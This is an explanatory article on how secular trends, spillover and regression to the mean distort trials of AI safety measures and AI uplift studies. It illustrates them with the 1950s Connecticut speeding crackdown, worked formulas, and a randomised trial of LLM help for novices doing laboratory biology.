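# Secular trends, spillover and regression to the mean in trials of AI safety measures and uplift studies

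## What the three distortions are

Secular trends, spillover and regression to the mean are three sources of error in studies of cause and effect. A secular trend is a change that was already under way before the intervention. Spillover is an effect of the intervention on people or things outside the treated group. Regression to the mean is the tendency of an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by one closer to the average. In AI research, these errors can affect trials of safety measures, which test whether a change to an AI system or its rules reduces harm, and uplift studies, which measure how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. A road safety campaign of the 1950s illustrates all three errors.

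### The Connecticut speeding crackdown

In 1955, 324 people died in traffic accidents in Connecticut, a record for the decade. On 23 December the governor, Abraham Ribicoff, announced that every driver convicted of speeding would lose their licence, for thirty days on a first offence, sixty on a second and indefinitely on a third. He appointed the local judges, and he threatened not to reappoint the lenient ones. Suspensions for speeding rose from 231 in the first half of 1955 to 5,398 in the first half of 1956. That spring Time's *Connecticut* carried his announcement that first-quarter deaths were down by nearly 15 per cent. In the whole of 1956, 284 people died, 12.3 per cent fewer than in 1955, and Ribicoff concluded that "we can say the program is definitely worthwhile".

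In *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (1968), Campbell and Ross considered what else could have produced these counts. They began by plotting nine years instead of two, which makes the 1956 drop look much less unusual. It was less than half the size of the previous year's rise, and only slightly larger than the drops in 1952 and 1954, when there was no crackdown.

They also pointed out that the high death toll of 1955 had very probably caused the crackdown, since governors act after terrible years. A terrible year is usually due partly to bad luck, which seldom repeats in full, so 1956 was likely to be better whatever Ribicoff did. The effect of an earthquake on the death rate would have been easier to study, because a region's earlier death rate doesn't cause earthquakes.

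The counts within the year fit this reading. By the beginning of September 1956, 194 people had died on the state's roads, against 195 at the same point in 1955. By subtraction, 39 of the forty "saved" lives belong to the last four months, and the last four months of 1955 were the stretch that ended in Ribicoff's announcement. Glass, in *Analysis of Data on the Connecticut Speeding Crackdown as a Time-Series Quasi-Experiment*, a companion paper in the same journal issue, worked with monthly figures and found that deaths per mile driven reached their highest point of 1951–1955 in December 1955. (A late effect of the campaign is possible too: the state police added unmarked cars and more radar in July.)

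Death rates also fell in 1956 in Massachusetts, Rhode Island, New York and New Jersey, none of which had a crackdown, and Rhode Island's fell by more than Connecticut's. Some of Connecticut's fall may therefore have come from conditions common to the region, in addition to a long decline in deaths per mile that Campbell and Ross attributed to things like better roads and medical care. Ribicoff preferred to compare his state with the country as a whole, where deaths were rising, which made his crackdown look more effective.

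The neighbouring states are also an imperfect comparison because drivers cross state lines, so the crackdown may have slowed traffic in Rhode Island too. Campbell and Ross called this kind of spillover "diffusion". If it happened, the comparison understates the crackdown's effect.

Campbell and Ross concluded that there had been a sustained fall in deaths but "no unequivocal proof" that the crackdown was responsible. Connecticut's death rate kept falling in 1957, 1958 and 1959 while Rhode Island's rose, and regression to the mean does not plausibly explain a gap that widens for three years. Glass compared the shift in Connecticut's monthly rate with the average shift in the other four states, and estimated that the difference had about a 6.5 per cent probability of arising by chance. More than half of that difference came from small rises in the other states rather than from the drop in Connecticut.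 He also warned that his test could show only whether a shift was bigger than the noise, not what caused it.

### Two kinds of AI study and the outcome nobody sees

An uplift study measures how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task, usually in a randomised trial. Researchers might give half of a class of biology students a chatbot, leave the other half with ordinary internet search, and compare how many steps of a laboratory procedure each half plans correctly. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed sixteen people experienced in running such studies; fifteen of the sixteen studies discussed were randomised trials with a control arm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because AI access can also leave performance unchanged or make it worse.

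A safety measure is any change meant to reduce harm from AI, such as retraining, a filter, a label, a usage limit or a platform rule. For example, a developer might retrain a chatbot to refuse requests for malicious code, then test the measure by counting how often the chatbot still complies.

Both kinds of study need a comparison that nobody can observe. The effect of a chatbot on a student on Tuesday afternoon is the difference between her outcome with it and her outcome without it, but only one of those outcomes happens. Statisticians call the missing one the counterfactual, and a study has to use something else in its place. Ribicoff used the previous year. A developer that compares this month's harmful answers with last month's is doing the same, and its conclusions are open to the same doubts.

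Random assignment provides a better stand-in. If a coin toss decides which students get the chatbot, skill, motivation and last week's bad luck don't affect who gets it, so the two groups differ at the outset only by chance. The control group's average score then estimates what the treated students would have scored without the chatbot. In Connecticut, by contrast, past outcomes determined who got the treatment and when.

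This reasoning also assumes that a person's outcome under a given treatment does not depend on what other people receive. The usual notation for that outcome already builds in this assumption, as VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) note in *On the definition of a confounder*. The no-interference assumption is one part of what statisticians call SUTVA, the stable unit treatment value assumption. The other part is that the treatment is the same for everybody, which an unannounced model update in the middle of a study can violate. If a student's score without a chatbot depends on whether her bench partner has one, she has no single score "without a chatbot" for the control arm to estimate.

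### The terms, with examples

A secular trend is a change in the outcome over time that would have happened without the intervention. For example, a company adds a filter to its chatbot in March and gets fewer complaints about harmful answers in June, but repeated retraining had been reducing complaints since the previous autumn. *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions* (Chen, Hemming and colleagues, 2015) describes a common form of this in hospitals, called a "rising tide". Public worry about a problem such as hospital infections prompts researchers to test a remedy and hospitals everywhere to try their own, so outcomes improve across the whole system during the test. The same seems likely to happen in trials of AI safety measures, since companies tend to adopt these measures when a harm is already in the news.

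Spillover is an effect of the intervention on units that were not assigned to receive it. In an office trial of an AI assistant, an employee who has the assistant might pass templates it wrote to a colleague who does not, and the colleague's work improves. Contamination occurs when members of the comparison group use the intervention themselves, as when that colleague opens a chatbot on her own phone. Chen and colleagues apply "contamination" to any leak from treated sites to control sites within a study, whereas Paskov and colleagues separate indirect diffusion from direct use. The distinction is worth keeping because the remedies differ. Participants in an AI study can usually get access to a chatbot if they have an internet connection. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees compared uplift studies with drug trials, where a patient in the control group would probably have no way to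 get the drug.

In displacement, a harm moves from treated units to untreated ones. For example, an image generator blocks fake nude pictures of real people, and some of its users take the same requests to a rival without such a block. This makes the safety measure look more effective than it is, because the rival's figures get worse as the first company's improve. The shared templates cause the opposite error, since help that leaks to the comparison group makes an intervention look weaker than it is.

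Regression to the mean is the tendency of units picked for an extreme measurement to score closer to the average when measured again. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recounts that Francis Galton described it more than a century ago, after he noticed that tall parents have children who are on average shorter than themselves. In medicine, the usual example is blood pressure. Any reading reflects both a person's usual level and temporary variation, so a group selected for high readings includes many people whose pressure was temporarily raised, and their next readings are lower on average. Similarly, an AI team might collect the fifty prompts that drew the worst answers from a chatbot, retrain it, and get milder answers to the same prompts. The old model would also have given some of those milder answers on a second try.

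Regression to the mean doesn't require any force pushing the scores back. Campbell and Ross called it a "tautological restatement" of the fact that two measurements of the same thing never agree perfectly. They added that in a series over time, scores drift towards the trend line, which may itself be rising or falling. A secular trend and regression can therefore easily occur together in one before-and-after figure. In principle they can be told apart, because a trend moves the whole population, whereas regression shows up only among units chosen for being extreme.

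### Which of these are confounding

Researchers often use the word "confounding" for all three. *Principles and Guidelines* contrasts the effect of AI access with the effects of "confounders", then lists contamination, spillover and mid-study model updates among the things that can mislead. This loose usage does little harm in conversation, but the strict meaning is narrower. Traditionally, a confounder is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, and *Confounding of three binary-variables counterfactual model* (2011) starts from this definition. VanderWeele and Shpitser give the modern formal version, in which there is confounding when the treatment people get is not independent of how they would fare with it or without it. They also explain that the looser textbook test, a variable associated with both treatment and outcome, is inadequate because adjusting for some such variables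 introduces bias where there was none.

A secular trend is confounding in this strict sense when the same pressure produces both the measure and the improvement. *Implementation of research evidence in orthopaedics* describes such a case in its review of three surgical trials. In two of them, surgeons changed their practice before the trial or as it began. The trials could not explain changes that large, because few of the country's hospitals took part. A shared influence on the profession probably led to both the research and the new habits. Similarly, a scandal over teenagers and chatbots could lead a company to set a usage limit in the same month that it leads parents to keep a closer watch.

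A secular trend can bias even a randomised trial if treated and untreated observations come from different dates. In a stepped-wedge trial, every group starts without the intervention and crosses over at a randomly chosen time, so most of the untreated data are early and most of the treated data are late. *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples* reports an example in which the outcome was rising in groups that had not yet crossed over. The intervention appeared to have a small benefit. After adjustment for calendar time, the estimate changed direction but was too uncertain to rule out a benefit.

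Regression to the mean counts as confounding when an extreme reading triggers the treatment. The 1955 toll prompted the crackdown and also made a fall in 1956 likely even without it. If a study instead enrols only low scorers and randomly assigns some of them an AI assistant, average scores still tend to rise in both groups, but that rise is unrelated to who got the assistant, so it doesn't confound the comparison.

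Spillover violates the no-interference assumption, which VanderWeele and Shpitser state separately, before they define confounding, so it is not confounding in this sense. The two groups may be perfectly comparable at the start of the study and the estimate can still be wrong by the end. Contamination is not confounding either, because assignment stays as random as it was and only the contrast in actual use shrinks. The distinction matters because analysts deal with confounding by adjusting for its causes, such as prior skill or an earlier score, and no such adjustment recovers an effect that has spread to the control arm.

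### What random assignment removes and what it leaves

A concurrent control is a comparison group measured over the same period as the treated group. Combined with random assignment, it deals with both trends and regression to the mean. The two groups are exposed to the same trends, and chance spreads the extreme scorers between them, so on average both effects shift the two groups' scores by the same amount and cancel out when the groups are compared.

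The change within each arm of a randomised trial can reflect regression to the mean as well as any effect of the treatment. Kypri (2020), in *Interpretation of within-group change in randomised trials*, argues that similar improvement in both arms of a Swedish trial of two kinds of telephone counselling for drinkers does not show that both kinds work, because people seek help when they are at their worst and many would have improved anyway. Control groups in trials of brief advice on drinking commonly cut down too. McCambridge, Kypri and McElduff (2014), in *Regression to the mean and alcohol consumption*, suspected that regression explained part of this, and followed 967 New Zealanders in a cohort study that was not part of such a trial. The higher a person's score on a drinking questionnaire at the start, the more it tended to fall over six months. An uplift study that reports how much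 its AI group improved but leaves out the control group's improvement has the same defect.

The control arm cancels only the part of a trend that both arms share. If a much better public chatbot comes out halfway through a study and the control group starts using it, that group gains something the treated group largely had already. A trend can also reduce the room for improvement before a study begins. Chen and colleagues discuss MERIT, a randomised trial of emergency teams for deteriorating hospital patients. The combined rate of cardiac arrests, unplanned intensive-care admissions and unexpected deaths was about 7 per thousand admissions before the teams started work, against 26 in an earlier study. Both arms then improved slightly, with no significant difference between them. That comparison may be fair and still be a poor guide to what the teams would do in a health system where outcomes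 were not already improving.

Randomly assigning individuals does not protect a trial against spillover. When treated employees share their templates, the control arm improves because of the treatment, and the difference between the arms shrinks. Recruiting more people from the same offices makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias. The closeness that makes a control group share the treated group's trends often also exposes it to the treatment's effects. Students on one course have the same teachers and deadlines, but they also talk to each other. Campbell and Ross faced this problem with their comparison states. A distant state would have been safe from Connecticut's influence, but the states with similar weather and driving habits were mostly its neighbors. Paskov and colleagues heard about the same problem from people who run uplift studies. Short, closely controlled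 sessions keep the two arms apart but bear little resemblance to ordinary work, while longer and more realistic studies give participants more chances to share what the AI gave them.

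## How large each distortion can be

Simple formulas give the size of each distortion from a few quantities, such as how fast the outcome was already changing or what share of the control group used the AI anyway. But researchers often have to guess at these quantities.

### Trends

If an outcome was already moving at a steady rate, a comparison of before and after picks up that movement along with the effect:

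before-and-after estimate = true effect + slope × elapsed time

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of a chatbot's answers to a set of risky prompts are harmful in March. The developer then adds a filter, and by September the share has fallen to 11%. If the share would have fallen by 1 percentage point a month without the filter, that trend accounts for 6 of the 9 points over the six months, and the filter for 3. A developer that credits the filter with all 9 points overstates its effect threefold.

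Elapsed time also multiplies any error in the slope. If harmful answers were falling by only half a point a month, the trend would account for 3 points over six months and the filter for 6. A few months of earlier data are seldom enough to estimate a slope that precisely, and nobody can be sure that the old slope would have continued.

*How to study improvement interventions*, an overview of study designs in health care, lists secular trends as the drawback of before-and-after studies without a comparison group. It describes studies with one as preferable, particularly if they use a difference-in-differences analysis, which subtracts the comparison group's change from the treated group's. The remaining bias is the difference between the slopes of the two groups' secular trends, multiplied by the elapsed time. If a rival chatbot without the filter improves by 0.7 points a month, the subtraction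 removes 4.2 of the 6 false points and leaves 1.8. Suitable comparison groups are often hard to find, according to the overview.

The same arithmetic applies to stepped-wedge trials, where the elapsed time is the gap between the average dates of the treated and untreated data. If that gap is five months and the outcome improves by 1 point a month, a simple comparison of treated with untreated data includes 5 points of improvement due to the trend.

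Subtracting a trend also works only if the trend shifts the groups with and without the measure by the same number of points. It doesn't when the trend and the measure remove the same harm. A filter that catches half of harmful answers lowers the rate by 10 percentage points when 20% of answers are harmful, but by only 6 points once other improvements have brought the rate down to 12%. Chen and colleagues suggest that a "rising tide" can narrow the gap between treated and control hospitals, and that this may be one reason promising interventions so often show no effect in controlled studies.

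### Contamination

Suppose that 40% of people with AI access complete a task and 20% of people without it do (these numbers are invented too). The true effect is 20 points. If a quarter of the control group use the AI anyway and benefit fully, the control group's success rate is three quarters of 20% plus a quarter of 40%, or 25%. The measured difference is then 15 points. In general, if a share c of the control group gets the full effect:

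measured difference = (1 − c) × true effect

The sample needed grows faster than the effect shrinks, because detecting half the difference takes four times as many people. *Contamination* (Hemming, Taljaard and colleagues, 2021) gives the growth factor for continuous outcomes as 1/(1 − c)², which is 1.78 when c is 0.25. The factor is slightly larger for the success rates in this example, because the control group's results become a little more variable as its rate rises from 20% to 25%. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula gives about 79 people per group without contamination and 150 with it, a factor of 1.9.

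A trial needs many more participants when contamination is high. In one of Hemming and colleagues' examples, a trial designed to detect a small effect needs 1,568 people per group with no contamination, 1,936 at 10%, 2,450 at 20% and 6,272 at 50%.

Torgerson (2001), in *Contamination in trials*, applied the same reasoning to a real trial of counselling for people at risk of heart disease. To detect a fall in smoking from 50% to 41%, the trial would have needed 1,282 participants if it had randomised individuals. It needed 2,000 because it randomised whole groups, partly to avoid contamination. Torgerson calculated that 2,000 individually randomised people would have been enough even with 20% contamination. The formula gives almost the same number, 2,003 (1,282 divided by 0.8²).

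Medical trials give some idea of realistic values for c. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination*, which covers mental health trials, found that typically about one in eight control participants received the treatment, which calls for a sample about 1.3 times as large. Torgerson cites a review of cancer trials in which an average of 18% of patients (range 10% to 36%) switched from one treatment to the other. At 36%, the sample has to be 2.4 times as large. Contamination could well be higher in uplift studies, since chatbots are easy to get hold of.

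Shared advice usually passes on only part of the benefit. Hemming and colleagues therefore replace c with the proportion of controls affected multiplied by the fraction of the treatment that reaches them. If half of the control group see templates that carry 30% of an assistant's benefit, the measured effect falls by 15%, from 20 points to 17. People in the AI group who never open the assistant also reduce the measured effect. If 80% of the AI group and 25% of the control group use it, the difference in use is 55 percentage points, and the intention-to-treat effect (the difference between the groups as assigned, whatever people actually used) is 11 points instead of 20.

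Torgerson writes that a larger sample can often overcome contamination, meaning that it raises the chance of detecting the diluted difference. *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* states that a larger sample alone cannot deal with contamination, referring to the bias, which leaves the estimate at 15 points. Torgerson also acknowledges the bias and warns that a trial could find a statistically significant effect that is too small to matter in practice.

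Whether an underestimate is tolerable depends on what the study is for. Hemming and colleagues recommend reading a diluted estimate as a lower bound on the benefit, provided that contamination runs in one direction and nothing else biases the trial. For a medical treatment this is a cautious reading, since the treatment is probably at least as good as it looks. But in an uplift study of a dangerous skill, an underestimate makes the chatbot look safer than it is. If researchers find that a chatbot barely helps novices plan a harmful procedure, and a third of the control group used a similar chatbot at home, the true uplift may be larger than the study suggests.

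The lower bound can fail too. *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* points out that when people switch treatments unevenly between the groups, the estimate may be too high or too low. Suppose a quarter of the control group use an older chatbot that misleads them, and only 10% of these people succeed instead of 20%. The control group's success rate falls to 17.5%, and the measured difference rises from 20 to 22.5 points.

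One correction is to divide the measured difference by 1 − c, which turns 15 points back into 20. This is the simplest way to estimate the complier average causal effect, the effect on people who use the treatment if and only if the trial assigns it to them. In simulations for *Contamination in trials of educational interventions*, such analyses were less biased than either intention-to-treat or per-protocol analyses (the latter keep only the participants who followed their assignment).

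The correction doesn't always recover the average effect. The quarter of participants who would use the AI against instructions may also know how to get the most from it, so they might gain 32 points while the others gain 16. The average is still 20, but the control group gains 8 points through contamination, so the trial measures 12. Dividing by 0.75 gives 16, which is correct for the participants who follow the instructions but too low for the participants as a whole.

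### Displacement

In another invented case, two platforms each have 100 abuse incidents a month. A filter removes 30 incidents from one platform, but 20 of these move to the other. The platforms now have 70 and 120 incidents, a gap of 50, although the total has fallen by only 10, from 200 to 190.

If the filter removes R incidents from its own platform and a share d of them reappears on the comparison platform, the gap between the platforms is R(1 + d) and the true reduction is R(1 − d). Here d is two-thirds, so the gap is five times the true reduction. If all 30 incidents had moved, the gap would have been 60 and the true reduction zero.

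*Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* divides the total effect of an intervention into direct and indirect effects. The filter's direct effect is 30 fewer incidents and its indirect effect is 20 more, so comparing the two platforms overstates what the filter does. The paper's own example is vaccine trials, where comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated people understates the vaccine's total benefit because vaccinated people also protect their neighbours.

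Adding comparison platforms makes displacement harder to see but does not reduce it. If the 20 displaced incidents spread evenly over ten rivals, each rival gains 2 and the gap is 32. That is close to the 30 incidents the filter removed from its own platform, so the comparison looks sound. The total has still fallen by only 10, which can be seen only by counting incidents across all eleven platforms.

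### Regression to the mean in scores

The statistical study of regression to the mean began with heredity. In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*, Galton compared the heights of 930 adult children with those of their 205 pairs of parents. He multiplied women's heights by 1.08 to make them comparable with men's, then averaged each couple's heights. The children's heights differed from the general average of 68¼ inches by about two-thirds as much as their parents' did, so couples 3 inches above average had children about 2 inches above it. Galton had already found that the offspring of unusually large or small seeds were closer to average size than their parents.

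He explained it by ancestry. A child inherits partly from remote ancestors, who are ordinary on average, and he compared their influence to water poured into wine. But the pattern also runs backwards. In the same data, a man 3 inches above average had parents who were only about 1 inch above it, and children cannot dilute their parents. Galton's explanation for this direction was a matter of numbers. Ordinary couples are so common that an exceptionally tall man is more often the unusual son of fairly ordinary parents than the typical son of exceptional ones. (The two fractions differ because the average of two people's heights varies less than one person's height.)

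The same reasoning applies to test scores, which mix skill with luck. The reliability r is the correlation between two measurements of the same people when nothing has changed. With m for the average score, and the same average and spread on both occasions, the expected second score of somebody who first scored y is:

E[Y₂ | Y₁ = y] = m + r(y − m)

If the average is 50 and the correlation between the two tests (r) is 0.6, a student who scores 30 should score about 38 next time. She was 20 points below average, and 60% of that deficit persists.

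Studies often select everybody below a cut-off, for example the weakest fifth of a class. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average gain of such a group without any treatment is:

expected gain = σ(1 − r) × φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and z is the cut-off's distance from the average in standard deviations. The height of the normal curve at z is φ, and the area under the curve to the left of z is Φ. The final fraction is how many standard deviations below average the selected group lies. Linden (2026), in *Regression to the Mean-Adjusted Sample-Size Determination*, traces this approach to Gardner and Hardy (1973) and Davis (1976).

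For the bottom fifth the fraction is 1.4. With an average of 50, a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.6, these students first average 36 and then 41.6, a gain of 5.6 points that nobody caused. The gain depends heavily on how reliable the test is and how extreme the selected group is, as these calculated values for the same invented test show:

| Reliability | Bottom half | Bottom fifth | Bottom 5% | Bottom 1% |
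|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| 0.6 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 10.7 |
| 0.4 | 4.8 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 16.0 |

Linden's paper shows how to allow for regression to the mean when planning a study without a control group. Suppose a researcher expects students from the bottom fifth to gain 8 points after a month with an AI tutor. Regression to the mean accounts for 5.6 of those points and the tutor for 2.4. If the researcher tests the gain against zero, nine students appear to be enough for an 80% chance of detecting it. With Linden's formula, the researcher tests the gain against 5.6 instead and needs 92 students.

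The result of the subtraction depends on the reliability estimate, r. Regression accounts for 7 of the 8 points if r is 0.5 and 4.2 if r is 0.7, so the tutor's share could be anywhere from 1 to 3.8 points. The method also assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed. As Linden notes, it does not correct the other weaknesses of a single-group study, which include trends.

A selected group can also move away from the average. Linden uses a more general formula from Khan and Olivier (2025), which replaces σ(1 − r) with σ₁ − rσ₂, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations at the first and second measurement. If the standard deviation of students' scores rises from 10 to 18 between the tests, this quantity is 10 − 0.6 × 18, or −0.8. The bottom fifth would then fall about 1 point further behind without treatment, and a before-and-after study would understate the tutor's effect.

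### Regression to the mean in prompts that fail

Tests of chatbots often record only whether an answer was harmful, and developers tend to retest the prompts that failed. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a harmful answer on one run and a refusal on the next. If each prompt has its own failure probability p, the share of failed prompts that fail again on an unchanged model is:

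expected refailure rate = E[p²]/E[p]

The expected share of failing prompts that fail again on a rerun is the average chance that a prompt fails twice divided by the average chance that it fails once. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 prompts fail 2% of the time and the other 500 fail 30% of the time. On the first run, about 10 prompts from the 2% group and 150 from the 30% group fail, 160 in total. If the developer reruns those 160 on the same model, about 45 fail again, or 28%. If the developer had retrained the model between the two runs and the retraining had no effect, about 115 prompts would still appear to be fixed.

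Rerunning all 1,000 prompts would reveal the mistake, because about 115 prompts that passed the first time would fail the second time, and the overall failure rate would still be 16%. The formula for scores gives the same answer if a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0. The correlation between two runs is only 0.15 in this example, far below the reliability of a decent exam, so single pass-or-fail results regress severely toward the mean.

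Real models behave somewhat like this invented one. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts twenty times each on each of four small open models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's word choice is. Another language model labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model. At the highest temperature alone, it changed across the five seeds for 13% to 24% of prompts.

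The models consistently refused most prompts. Responses varied mainly on the prompts that the models answered more often, which are the ones a search for failures finds. One request for harmful instructions drew three refusals, nine partial answers and eight full ones. A developer who saw a full answer to it would have about a 60% chance of getting a milder response on the next run without changing anything.

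Some of this instability came from inconsistent labelling by the judge, which was the only reason that at least 9 of the 81 prompts changed label at temperature zero for one model. Inconsistent labelling also produces regression to the mean, because a harmless answer that the judge mislabels as harmful joins the list of failures and will probably drop off it at the next grading. Larsen's models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the rates may differ for the much larger models behind commercial chatbots.

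Ordinary benchmarks show a similar pattern. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared two Llama models, and separately two Qwen models, question by question. Scores mostly rose on questions where the first model of a pair had done badly, and mostly fell where it had done well. The paper attributes this to regression to the mean, but argues that regression can't explain all of the change, because Llama 3.1 did worse in physics but better in economics, law and psychology, and the subjects that got worse differed between the families. That argument is suggestive but not decisive, since chance could have raised scores in different subjects in each family's first round. The paper also found a larger number of reliable improvements than chance would produce, which is stronger evidence of real change.

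Statisticians have extended the formulas to outcomes of this kind. *Regression to the mean for the bivariate binomial distribution* (2019) covers the number of successes in a fixed number of trials, which would suit prompts that a developer runs ten times each. *Quantifying and Estimating Regression to the Mean Effect for Bivariate Beta-Binomial Distribution* (2024) allows the chance of success to vary, as it does between prompts. Wilson's *A method for quantifying the regression to the mean effect* covers yes-or-no outcomes in studies with no control group and limited baseline data.

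### Which errors cancel, and how they combine

Random assignment with concurrent groups removes the 6 points of trend and the 5.6 points of regression to the mean from the comparison, but not the 5 points lost to contamination or the 20 displaced incidents.

But regression cancels only on average. Suppose the AI group happens to start 3 points below the control group on the test with a reliability of 0.6. Without any treatment, 1.8 points of that gap would persist and 1.2 would close. Comparing final scores therefore understates the AI's effect by 1.8 points, while comparing gains overstates it by 1.2. Analysis of covariance, which adjusts the final scores for the starting scores, removes approximately the 1.8 points that would persist.

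Without a control group, trend and regression often bias the estimate in the same direction. Suppose a company gives an AI assistant to the weakest fifth of its support staff, and staff improve by half a point a month with experience. After six months, regression contributes 5.6 points and experience 3, so an assistant that has no effect appears to improve performance by 8.6 points. The two can also bias the estimate in opposite directions. A chatbot's failure rate may rise over time as attackers get better at tricking it, while a retest of its worst failures makes the rate appear to fall.

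Contamination can change over the course of a study. If 10% of the control group use a chatbot in the first month and 40% do in the last, a constant true effect of 20 points is measured as 18 points at first and 12 at the end. The AI seems to have become less useful because more of the control group are using it.

Choosing a comparison group for its starting scores can introduce regression to the mean. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* reports that matching on earlier outcomes reduces bias in some settings and creates it in others. Suppose a safety measure covers platforms that typically score 40 on a safety index, while other platforms average 50. A researcher matches the treated platforms with untreated ones that also scored 40. Many of these untreated platforms had an unusually bad month, and with a standard deviation of 10 in both populations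 and a reliability of 0.6, their next average is 44. The treated platforms were at their normal level and stay at 40, so a measure with no effect appears to have made safety 4 points worse. Matching would have helped if both groups came from the same population and the treated platforms got the measure because of a bad month, since both groups would then recover by the same amount.

Two errors can also cancel and leave a correct figure. Suppose the company that gives an assistant to the weakest fifth of its staff now compares their gain with that of everybody else. Through regression, the weakest fifth gain 5.6 points and the others, who started above average, lose 1.4, which adds 7 points of false benefit to the comparison. If the assistant really adds 10 points for anyone who uses it, and 70% of the other staff have started using it on their own, their average score rises by 7 points and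 the company measures the correct effect of 10. If it then repeats the study by randomly assigning the assistant within the weakest fifth, the regression cancels. But if 70% of the new control group still use the assistant on their own, the company would measure an effect of 3 in this better study.

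## Randomised uplift trials in controlled settings

Researchers can prevent most contamination by controlling the rooms, computers and internet connection that participants use. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site did this for eight weeks in a biology laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to test whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, help beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to produce a virus. LLM access made no significant difference to the main outcome. Leaks between the groups with and without LLM access cannot explain this result, but the trial was too small to rule out the possibility that access doubled a low success rate.

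### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups had the same five tasks, which ranged from measuring out liquids accurately to growing cells and producing a harmless virus. The researchers supplied equipment and materials but no instructions, and participants could attempt each task as often as they liked.

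The preregistered main outcome was success in all three central tasks. Four people in the LLM arm (5.2%) and five in the control arm (6.6%) achieved this. A one-sided test for a benefit from LLMs gave a P value of 0.759. If LLMs made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about three times in four.

In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with LLMs succeeded, against 55.3% of controls (P = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5% (P = 0.025). This evidence is fairly weak because the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. There were also signs of a benefit elsewhere. Hong and colleagues broke the later tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them a larger share of the LLM arm than of the control arm got that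 far.

Because so few people completed the central tasks, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that LLM access multiplies the chance of success in a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 (if the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value is in this range). They had not planned this analysis before the trial, and it assumes that the effect of LLMs on one task is evidence about their effect on another. The estimate suggests that a modest benefit is more likely than none, and that a very large one is unlikely.

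### How the researchers kept the arms apart

The researchers blocked LLMs, including the AI summaries in search engines, on both the controls' laptops and the laboratory's network, so a control who got round one block would still have met the other. They also blocked email, messaging apps and chatrooms for everyone, and let participants read discussion forums but not post on them. This protected the trial against spillover as well as contamination, since a control could otherwise have messaged a friend in the LLM arm for advice. The two arms worked in separate rooms.

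All participants took a four-hour course on using LLMs before random assignment. If only the LLM arm had taken it, the trial would have measured the combined effect of the course and the chatbot. The drawback was that the controls learned to use a tool they then had to avoid for eight weeks.

The assessors did not know which participants had used an LLM. Two coordinators who took no part in the assessment collected the samples under coded names and mixed the two arms' samples together. Participants knew which arm they were in, because there is no placebo for a chatbot. Between weeks two and eight, controls became more convinced that an LLM would have helped them, while participants in the LLM arm became less convinced that it was helping. Controls may therefore have been increasingly tempted to cheat by using an LLM.

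The blocks worked only inside the building, and after four hours participants went home to their own phones and computers. The rules barred participants from studying for the tasks at home and controls from using LLMs for help, but the researchers had to rely on participants to follow these rules and to admit it if they broke them.

### Why leaks do not explain the result

In a survey at the end of the study, 65 of the 76 controls said they had never used an AI tool during it. Two said they had used one once, two said they had used one occasionally (in at most a quarter of sessions), and seven did not answer. If all four users had AI help in a quarter of their sessions, this would equal one person's sessions out of 76, or about 1.3% of all control sessions. If the two who used AI once are counted as having one AI-assisted session each, the figure falls to about 0.7%.

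A single session might pass on most of an LLM's benefit, for example if a chatbot wrote a plan that the participant then followed for weeks. But the four users made up only 5.3% of the control arm. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around a difference of 21.6 percentage points, and by the dilution formula this would have fallen only to 20.5 even if all four had got the full benefit. They also repeated the analysis without these four people, and their conclusions stayed the same.

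All of this is self-reported, and the bonus for completing the study may have discouraged some participants from admitting that they had broken its rules. The seven who gave no answer probably did not raise the control arm's success rate, because they had withdrawn or lost touch with the researchers, whereas all five controls who completed the central tasks had attended at least 35 sessions.

Even widespread secret use of chatbots by the controls would not fully explain the result. Contamination does not affect the LLM arm's performance, and only 4 of the 77 people in that arm completed the central tasks. If secret use had caused all the controls' successes, the benefit measured without it would still have been only about 5 percentage points, a quarter of what the researchers had planned for.

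People in the LLM arm who hardly used the LLMs could also have diluted the effect. Two people in that arm left within 48 hours without trying one, and use varied enormously among the rest. However, heavier users were not clearly more successful at growing cells. More use could still have helped, since people who are struggling may ask a chatbot more questions.

### Too few successes

The trial's low power is a separate problem. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of controls and 40.4% of the LLM arm to complete the central tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per arm would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The experts and forecasters they surveyed were also too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%. The tasks were much harder for beginners than pilot tests had suggested.

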